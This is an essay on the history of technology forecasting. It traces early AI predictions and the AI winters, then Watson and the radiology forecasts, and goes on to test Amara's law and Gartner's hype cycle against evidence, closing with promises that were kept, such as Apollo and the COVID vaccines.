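Chess seemed the best test of general intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who report that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed the principles of great chess playing were the principles of all intelligent behaviour. These researchers seem to have paid little attention to the many strong chess players who are unexceptional at everything else.

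Good extrapolated from animals in a similar way. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that a machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one that matched the baby Newton only slightly more than that. In a footnote, he relayed a warning from his colleague R. A. Fairthorne that experiments with small artificial neural networks might be very misleading about large ones.

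### Why the programs did not scale

A chess program chooses a move by working out what could follow it. If each player has b possible moves at every turn, the number of positions it must consider is

positions = bᵈ

where d is the number of turns it looks ahead, counting each player's turn separately. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves:

| Turns ahead | Positions | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at 200 million a second |
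|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About 1 second | Almost none |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 3 weeks | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 87,000 years | 5 months |

A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two turns further ahead. Programmers learned to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, which at best roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in the same time, but the work still grows exponentially with depth. Researchers called this the combinatorial explosion, and Michie called it the natural enemy of everyone who worked on AI.

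A program could sometimes avoid the explosion if it knew the right fact. Michie gives the example of working out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. A program that tries every arrangement faces an enormous search, and no computer could finish the search on a larger board. But each domino covers one white square and one black one, and the two missing corners are the same colour, so dominoes cannot exactly cover such a board of any even size. In 1973 nobody could write a program that would discover the colour argument by itself.

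Most everyday problems need far more knowledge than this. Michie borrows an example from Terry Winograd, an AI researcher at MIT, about councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. If the reason given is that "they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if it is that "they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know something about councils, demonstrations and politics to tell who is meant. Someone translating into French has to know too, because French uses a different word for "they" when it refers only to women.

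Programmers could not write this knowledge down, because people do not know how they do much of what they do. The *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man* (Burck, 1964) quotes two researchers who observed that people often cannot say how they recognise a pattern. Michie thought this explained why people underestimated robotics. Everyone is an expert at walking and handling objects after a lifetime of practice, and so assumes that these tasks are easy. He argued that a trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a computer than the flight to the Moon, because a few equations described everything the Apollo computer had to deal with, whereas on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked or the door locked.

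Computers were also extremely slow. In 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. By one comparison that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. That increase in speed would let the full chess search above look only about four more turns ahead. Speed alone would not have made the forecasts come true, because nobody would have known how to connect ten billion components to simulate a brain, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963.

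### Dreyfus and the other sceptics

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the fullest early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people solve hard problems by noticing what matters in a situation, tolerating ambiguity and drawing on a vague awareness of everything in the background, rather than by running through the possibilities quickly. The programs of the time did none of this, so their success on simple problems did not show that they would manage harder ones.

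According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented Dreyfus. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers until he read Dreyfus's report, which he found largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

Dreyfus was wrong in two respects. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the explicit rules and symbols of his day. Taken literally, that claim has proved false, because modern neural networks run on digital computers and usually interpret "they" correctly in Winograd's sentences. He also underestimated how well a machine could play chess by calculation alone. In 1965 he stressed how poorly chess programs played, and in 1967 he lost to one, MIT's Mac Hack. He pointed out, correctly, that he had been describing the programs that existed when he wrote.

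Other sceptics had better standing among engineers. Shannon suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. He did not expect spectacular results from such work for a decade or two. At the same meeting, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 could learn to read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

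Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question in the 1960s for fewer than 15 hours, he might have believed the optimists, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is a guess made with hindsight.

### Two reports and the first AI winter

Machine translation was the first part of AI research to lose its funding. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating several languages in important fields within three to five years.

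In 1966 a government advisory committee chaired by Pierce reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The American government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. Michie blamed the failure on the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject.

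The British government commissioned a wider review from James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics. In his 1973 report, he wrote that AI had fallen far short of its promises and blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Histories often date the first "AI winter", a period of little funding or interest, to about 1973, when the American defence research agency also cut its spending. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, instead remembered the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. But Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard general intelligence would be.

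The retreat went too far in neural network research. In 1969, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks, and funding for the research soon almost disappeared. Later networks with more layers do not have those limits and are the basis of today's AI. Fairthorne had been right that small networks would mislead people, but in this case the small networks made large ones look less promising than they were.

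### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Researchers responded by pursuing a more modest goal, building expert systems that each applied a specialist's knowledge to one narrow task, usually as several hundred or several thousand rules. DENDRAL, which began in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Michie reports that one compound had more than 11 million possible arrangements of its atoms. DENDRAL used its knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement to reduce these to 22,366, then used a second kind of measurement to reduce them to one.

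Businesses took up expert systems in the 1980s. R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation put together orders for computers, was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its planners hoped for machines that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes, and Britain's restored the funding cut after Lighthill's report. By the time Japan's main project ended in 1992, it had cost more than $300 million. It had produced some fast parallel computers that few companies wanted, but none that could do what the planners had hoped.

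Muehlhauser concludes that people in the 1980s were excited mostly about narrow commercial software, not general intelligence. By that standard, the second wave kept some of its promises. It still ended in disappointment, because expert systems were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their rules did not cover. Senior researchers had expected this, and they coined the phrase "AI winter" at a conference in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues who were promising too much.

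### What most researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were famous, but they may not have been typical. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Michie published the results as a graph, and Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a later paper:

| Answer | Share | Latest date |
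|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

The first two groups, 59% of the total, were too optimistic, assuming no computer had reached that level by the end of 2022. The largest group has not been wrong so far. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than in almost every survey since, in which experts have typically said 30 to 40. Respondents chose from only about five answers, so some who ticked 50 may have had 35 in mind. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, little is known about how the organisers ran the poll.

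The best-known collection of AI forecasts, analysed in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), contains 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third of the forecasts they considered expert put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed had a similar spread. The data did not support the popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

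Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, which many people took as proof that expertise was useless. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the two men mistook a spreadsheet column showing how each person reached a prediction for one showing whether that person was an expert, so Good and several other forecasters appeared in both groups. Both men accepted the correction. In Armstrong's new breakdown, 27% of AI researchers' forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on general AI and 13% for those outside AI and futurism.

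The collection has other weaknesses. A cleaned version without duplicates or survey averages contains only 65 forecasts, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. People who volunteer predictions in public also tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

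Even so, the early optimism shows up in the data. The six forecasts from before 1980 all predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If forecasters in every period had been equally optimistic, all six would fall below the median by chance only 1.6% of the time.

### How late the forecasts came true

| Forecast | Due | Position in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon) | 1967 | Happened in 1997 | 30 years |
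| Important new theorem (Simon) | 1967 | 1996, on a loose reading | 29 years |
| Music that critics admire (Simon) | 1967 | Arguably the 1990s | About 30 years |
| Psychological theories as programs (Simon) | 1967 | Has not happened | 59 years so far |
| Machine translation in important fields (Dostert) | 1957–59 | Rough by the late 1990s, good by the late 2010s | About 40 to 60 years |
| Explosive machine-led science (Good) | 1978 | Medicine does not make giant strides every month | 48 years so far |
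| Any work a man can do (Simon) | 1980 | Has not happened | 46 years so far |
| AI substantially solved (Minsky) | About 1997 | Disputed | About 30 years so far |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Computers could already play by the rules in 1967, when Mac Hack entered human tournaments and played like an ordinary club member. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Simon's chess programs had imitated the way people consider only a few promising moves, and IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts them with stronger programs that relied on massive computing power. Deep Blue's victory therefore revealed little about the rest of human thought, and the machine could not play draughts.

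In 1996, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the theorem, a conjecture in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. The program did not "discover" anything, because people had posed the problem, though AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics. For music, the best candidate from that decade is a program by the composer David Cope. An audience in Oregon, rather than a panel of critics, took one of its pieces for genuine Bach.

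Simon still defended his predictions in 1998, when the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where he had published the one about chess. In his emailed reply (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. This is defensible if the only question is whether computers would ever do these things, but chess took forty years rather than the ten he had allowed.

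When machine translation became usable depends on the quality required. A Canadian system was routinely translating weather forecasts by 1977, and free websites offered rough translations of almost anything from the late 1990s. From 2016, services that used neural networks produced much more fluent translations. The networks learned from enormous collections of translated text, which gave them much of the background knowledge that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

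Minsky's claim that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm is the hardest to judge. On a generous reading, it came true in the 2020s, because language models can now attempt most kinds of intellectual work. It has not yet come true if it requires a system with the brain's full range, which even an optimist like Demis Hassabis thinks nobody has built.

### Watson and the radiologists

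Later AI developers also made broad promises after narrow successes. In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The next day, IBM announced that it would adapt the system for medicine, with the first products expected in 18 to 24 months.

IBM unveiled its first commercial products for cancer care almost exactly on schedule, in February 2013, but doctors found much less use for them than IBM had expected. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a version of Watson and shelved it without using it to treat patients. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, reached dozens of hospitals. In one Indian study its advice matched specialists' advice in 93% of breast cancer cases, but agreeing with doctors does not help patients live longer. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM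 documents described some of the product's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business.

A quiz question has one short answer, usually found in an encyclopedia, but cancer patients have messy records, and for many of them no trial has shown which treatment is best. IBM's engineers had trained Watson for Oncology partly on invented cases.

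In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI has become good at reading some kinds of scan. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used it to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, perform procedures and discuss results with patients and other doctors. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

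An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out in the early 2020s, when hospitals still didn't have enough of them. His longer deadline falls in November 2026.

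## Amara's law and the hype cycle put to the test

Geoffrey Hinton has defended his forecast about radiologists by saying that he had the timing wrong but not the direction. This is a common defence, and its general form is Amara's law, which states that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the law is right, early disappointment is no reason to give up on a technology. The hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner uses to advise companies, has much the same implication.

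Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates his saying to 1978 but gives no source. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says nobody is sure when Amara said it, though colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already circulating in 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider's book *Libraries of the Future* quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* discusses another version, which compares one year with ten, and names Amara as its most probable source.

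The versions differ on when the short run ends. Licklider put the end at one to five years. Ridley, as quoted in Zender's reading notes, later put the turning point at about fifteen. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an invention over its first ten years and too little over its first twenty. An invention that is still a disappointment after eight years therefore supports Ridley's version and contradicts Licklider's.

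### A version that could turn out false

A fair test needs two forecasts of the same quantity, made at the same time, one for a near date and one for a far date. The law requires them to be wrong in opposite directions:

near forecast > near result, and far forecast < far result

A test of Amara's law needs short-term and long-term forecasts made at the same time, because a forecaster who has watched the first ten years go badly will lower the next forecast. Both forecasts must also be about the same quantity. Otherwise, anyone could pair a failed forecast of cures with the fall in sequencing costs and call the law confirmed.

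Three of the promises in earlier sections came with figures for two dates:

| Set in | Quantity | Near date | Far date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | American nuclear capacity (low forecast) | 1985: 230 gigawatts forecast, about 80 built | 2000: 850 forecast, about 100 built |
| 1971 | American cancer mortality, compared with 1970 | 1980: down by a third forecast, up 5% | 2000: down by two-thirds forecast, almost unchanged |
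| 2007 | American cellulosic fuel | 2010: 100 million gallons required, almost none made | 2022: 16 billion required, under 0.7 billion made |

The figures for nuclear capacity, cancer deaths and fuel were all too optimistic at both the earlier and later dates. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast almost three times the actual nuclear capacity 11 years ahead and more than eight times 26 years ahead. Frank Rauscher's targets for cancer deaths also missed by more in 2000 than in 1980. The fuel figures are weaker evidence because Congress set them as requirements, not predictions.

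These three cases show that Amara's law has exceptions, but not how common they are, since all three are well-known disappointments. A larger sample exists, but only for the long run. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts score the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and they judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, compared with about 80% of those in computers and communications.

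Kahn and Wiener thus expected too much over 33 years in most fields, the reverse of what the law predicts. But scoring a list of forecasts counts every expected development that failed to happen while missing developments the forecasters didn't expect. If people underestimate the long run mainly by failing to imagine things, this method will make them look more optimistic than they were.

Delphi surveys could provide a better test. In these surveys, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, usually about when an event will happen, and see one another's anonymous answers. If Amara's law is right, events expected within five years should tend to happen late, and those expected in thirty years should tend to happen early. The test would have to include events that have not yet happened, because leaving them out would remove the longest delays and make the experts look more cautious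 than they were.

Without dates for the short run and the long run, Amara's law fits almost any history. A defender can say that a technology that has disappointed people for forty years is still in its short run, and that any technology that succeeds has reached its long run. Eric Drexler's molecular assemblers therefore fit the law as well as the internet does. The only hard case would be a technology that did better than expected at first and worse later, and even then the defender could say that its real long run was still to come.

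### Why people might err in both directions

The economist Shane Greenstein proposes a reason for each half of the law in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). Engineers develop a product in a laboratory, where somebody has already defined the problem. Their customers work in organisations with purchasing rules, old equipment and departments that want different things, so the first version usually fails for reasons that look obvious afterwards. He calls these obstacles friction.

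One of his examples is VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but a coloured overlay that they could show to patients won them over. Many patients never have a diagnosed cavity filled, and the picture helped persuade them to get treatment. The company learned this only by talking to dentists.

Greenstein attributes the second half of the law to accumulation. Thousands of firms experiment at once and copy what works, and others build on the results. Music files small enough to send over the internet existed in the 1990s, but the file-sharing service Napster had no licences from record companies and no way to pay them. Companies and standards bodies spent years working out licences, patent fees and payment systems. The eventual result was subscription streaming, which nobody had designed at the outset.

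Greenstein's account explains delays but gives no way to estimate their length. It also explains why people fail to foresee what a technology will be used for, which is not quite the same as expecting too little of it. Someone who predicted in 1995 that everyone would soon do all their shopping online was too optimistic about shopping and may never have thought about streaming.

The best-known example of a long delay is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

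In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This usually required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still ran well had little reason to scrap it. David linked the change to about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

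Writers on AI and computers often cite this history as support for Amara's law, but it is evidence only about the delay. A full test would also need forecasts made in the 1880s for both 1900 and 1930, because the law is about what people expected motors to do, and David measured only what they did for factories.

Sociologists have a different explanation for the early optimism. In the early 1990s, Harro van Lente studied how promises work in research, and he later reviewed the field with Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). On their account, a promise is partly a tool for attracting money and allies. Once funders have accepted it, researchers have to work towards it as if it were a requirement. Researchers who make modest promises may lose grants to those who make bold ones. Congress's 1970 resolution to conquer cancer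 by 1976 is an example, since scientists who doubted it had nothing to gain by objecting.

A promise can also come true partly because people act on it. Chipmakers long invested on the assumption that their rivals would keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and this helped the doubling continue.

If rewards for boldness are the main cause of overestimates, they should inflate distant forecasts at least as much as near ones, since a scientist who promises a cure in thirty years will probably have retired before anyone can check. This explanation therefore supports Amara's claim that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects, but counts against his claim that they underestimate its long-run effects. It fits the forecasts for nuclear power and cancer better than the full law does.

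### How Gartner draws the curve

Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995 and now publishes a great many of them. According to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*, it produces more than 130 a year, covering over 1,900 innovations. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained the method to clients. The curve shows how visible a technology is over time, and it has five stages:

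| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before there is a usable product |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Start-ups multiply, but hardly anyone has adopted the technology |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Trials fail, the press loses interest and suppliers merge or close; adoption is below 5% |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Better products appear, and adoption grows towards 30% |
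| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of the intended users |

A normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the hype cycle. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve using what Linden and Fenn call a "consensus assessment" of hype and maturity. Early on, they go mainly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The same technology can be at different points on different charts. In 2003, for example, speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

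Gartner now calls the hype cycle an "objective map", and Linden and Fenn wrote of an "inevitable pattern" of excitement and disillusionment, but the exceptions they list make the pattern much less inevitable. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies work but interest too few users, and may stay in the trough until they become obsolete. Others merge, split, are absorbed into other products or fail before reaching the plateau. It is hard to think of a technology that would fit neither the pattern nor one of these exceptions.

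The hype cycle is also a different claim from Amara's law, although people often treat the two as one. Its curve tracks how people feel about a technology, while Amara's law compares what they expected with what happened. Gartner usually draws the plateau well below the peak, so if the curve's height measures expectations, a technology could complete the whole cycle without achieving what people hoped for at the peak.

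### What happened when people checked

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's placements with the number of news articles and internet searches for three of the technologies: tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base its placements on a mathematical model.

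Steinert returned to the question with a wider set of Gartner's records. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for evidence of hype cycles in the company's technology databases and found that the records did not match the model consistently. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within older models of how technologies develop and without assuming that every technology has all three.

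Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed roughly the first twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts for emerging technologies. He had searched for such a review and found none, he explained in a LinkedIn article from December 2016, the opening of which appears in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". More than 200 technologies had been on the charts, over 50 of them in one year only. Mullany found just a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve more or less as predicted.

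In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

Together, the two estimates imply that only about half of the technologies entered the trough. If four in ten of those that entered it recovered, and all of these reached widespread use, then half of the total must have entered for a fifth to complete the cycle. The rest either became popular without a slump or faded without one that Gartner recorded.

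Six in ten is probably too high an estimate of permanent failure. A technology that was still in the trough when the data ended may yet recover, and one that leaves the charts may do well under another name. Artificial intelligence went in and out of favour for decades.

A more basic weakness is that all of these tests, except the news and search counts, rely on placements by Gartner analysts who already knew the curve. An analyst who believes that a trough follows every peak has a reason to put last year's fashionable technology in the trough this year. Even a neat fit would therefore have been weak evidence that technologies follow the curve. The poor fit is stronger evidence that they do not, although some of the gaps may only reflect how analysts choose which technologies to show.

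Whether a technology has followed the hype cycle depends heavily on judgement. Mullany counted cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet, among the few that had. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* instead cites it as a technology that rose in "a pretty straight line", with no euphoria or bust. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that the data were "vibe-based", which made it hard to say much about them definitively.

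Counts of news articles avoid that problem, but they measure attention rather than hope, so a wave of articles about failed trials would look like a peak. Steinert and Leifer counted articles for only three technologies, all from the same industry.

### Generative AI on the curve

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, first appeared on Gartner's hype cycle for emerging technologies in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). In August 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI had passed the peak. A year later it was in the trough, and BigDATAwire (2025) reported that many projects were stalling and only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI.

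Generative AI did not meet the hype cycle's 2003 definition of the trough in 2025. Under that definition, adoption is below 5%, suppliers are closing and the press is losing interest. About 5% of American companies were already using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2024. That share then rose, as did the leading suppliers' revenue, and the press remained interested.

Gartner can fairly reply that many corporate buyers were disappointed, and that the vertical axis of the hype cycle, as Gartner now describes it, measures expectations. But then the trough does not show whether people are using a technology or whether it is improving. A manager who took "trough" to mean that generative AI had stalled would have been badly wrong.

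The placements for 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the old definitions. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site Digital Today, relays The Register's account of a Gartner chart on which none of the 30 generative AI technologies had reached the plateau. Applications such as coding assistants were still on the slope, although more than half of their target markets had reportedly adopted generative AI, and Linden and Fenn had the plateau starting at about 30% adoption.

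A chart with 30 entries also makes it hard to judge whether the earlier placement was right. If coding assistants thrive and another entry disappears, Gartner can cite either as an example of a technology following the curve. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* gave a more definite warning about generative AI, since by its figures a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of getting out. Some applications apparently got out within a year, which is consistent with a 40% chance and may also mean that the trough was never very deep.

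Gartner's forecasts with dates and percentages are more useful than its curve because they can be proved wrong. In 2024 it predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial by the end of 2025, as APMdigest's *Gartner* reports. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner expects at least half of such projects to go over budget through 2028. Checking either forecast would require a reliable count of all the projects, including those that companies would prefer not to disclose.

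Figures from Gartner (2026) would make a good test of the first half of Amara's law. In October 2026, Gartner reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. If the share is still below 60% in October 2028, these organisations will have overestimated the short run. Testing the second half would require them to say now what they expect for 2040.

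### When the defence cannot fail

In 2010, Francis Collins defended the Human Genome Project with Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The short-run half described what had already happened, but he used the long-run half to predict benefits without setting a date by which they should arrive.

Both technologies that later succeed and technologies that never do can disappoint people early on, and The Economist estimates that the failures are more numerous. Ten years of disappointment alone is therefore not enough reason to be confident that a technology will exceed people's hopes in the next ten.

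Nuclear power shows how badly the defence can mislead. Someone applying Amara's law in 1985 could have accepted that the AEC's short-run forecast had been too high and still predicted that its forecast for 2000 would prove too low. The forecast for 2000 was also too high, and by a wider margin.

The second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects, is also hard to apply to very large promises. Hardly any result could exceed the revolution in medicine that President Clinton promised in 2000, so nobody who believed him could have underestimated the long-run effects of genomics. Genomics could do an enormous amount of good over the next fifty years and still not exceed what he promised.

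Collins could have made a better argument from how long drugs take to develop. If it takes 21 years on average to get from a genetic association to an approved drug, critics in 2010 were judging research from 2005 to 2010 far too early. By the same figure, drugs based on those associations should reach patients between about 2026 and 2031. If very few have done so by the mid-2030s, slow drug development will no longer be an adequate excuse.

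## Kept promises and forecasts that were too slow

Nuclear power, the war on cancer and early AI became standard examples of broken promises because they disappointed people. Writers who warn against hype look for cases like these, and few mention promises that were kept on time, so we can't use a list of well-known failures to estimate how often promises fail.

### What a list of failures leaves out

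In a made-up example, people keep 600 of 1,000 bold promises about technology. One in ten of the broken promises becomes a famous cautionary tale, but people remember only one in a hundred of the kept ones as promises.

| | All promises | Famous promises |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 600 | 6 |
| Broken | 400 | 40 |
| Share broken | 40% | 87% |

Anyone who knew only the 46 famous cases would think that promises fail more than twice as often as they do. The size of the error depends on how much more memorable failures are:

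odds of failure among famous cases = true odds × (chance that a broken promise becomes famous ÷ chance that a kept one does)

In this example the second term is 10. If it were 100, the same 40 failures and 6 successes would fit a true failure rate of only about 6%. Nobody has measured the second term for real promises.

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Optimists hand-pick the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the COVID-19 vaccines in the same way. These examples can show that people sometimes keep very large promises, but not how often they do.

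### The atomic bomb and the Moon landing

The American effort to build an atomic bomb, soon known as the Manhattan Project, ran close to a schedule that the physicist Arthur Compton set in January 1942. He wanted a nuclear chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the chain reaction in December 1942, a month early. The first bomb test took place on 16 July 1945, about six months late.

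Nobody knew at the start which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the government paid for several at once. It also supported work on more than one bomb design. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from the new reactors would explode too early in the simple gun-like design they had planned. The laboratory at Los Alamos switched to a harder design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives, which a small group had been studying since 1943. The project cost about $2 billion, several times what its planners had expected in 1942.

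President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back "before this decade is out". By then the United States had sent one person into space, for 15 minutes. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

In April, before making his promise, Kennedy asked his advisers for a goal in space that America could reach before the Soviet Union. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that a crash programme could put people on the Moon in 1967 or 1968, so the public deadline left a margin of a year or more. NASA needed that margin, because a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967 and delayed the first crewed Apollo flight until October 1968.

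Both projects started from physics that scientists already understood, the condition Casadevall and Fang set for a successful "moonshot". Each had a government as its only customer, and neither had to produce anything cheap. Kennedy promised a technical milestone, a landing, rather than affordable space travel. Nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972.

The organisations involved did much worse when they promised low costs or wide use. NASA later planned the Space Shuttle, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories in 1947, later forecast 850 gigawatts of nuclear power. Both still had capable engineers and plenty of money, so these failures probably had more to do with the kind of promise than with the people who made it.

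### A vaccine in eleven months

Developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years, and the previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. British regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months later. That was about 11 times as fast as usual.

Developers saved most of this time by overlapping steps. A company normally finishes a small trial, studies the results and raises more money before it starts a larger trial. In 2020 companies prepared the large trials while the small ones were still running, and regulators read the data as they came in. Factories began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies could afford this because governments had ordered in advance or paid for the work directly.

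The final trials were large, and Pfizer's enrolled about 43,000 people. Such a trial can't finish until enough volunteers catch the disease, and the virus was spreading so fast that Pfizer had 170 cases by mid-November. The same trial could have taken years with a rarer disease.

The eleven months were only the last part of about thirty years of research. Researchers showed in 1990 that mice injected with messenger RNA made the protein it encoded. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter the molecule so that it provoked less inflammation. By 2017 scientists working on earlier coronaviruses had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. The fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells were also ready.

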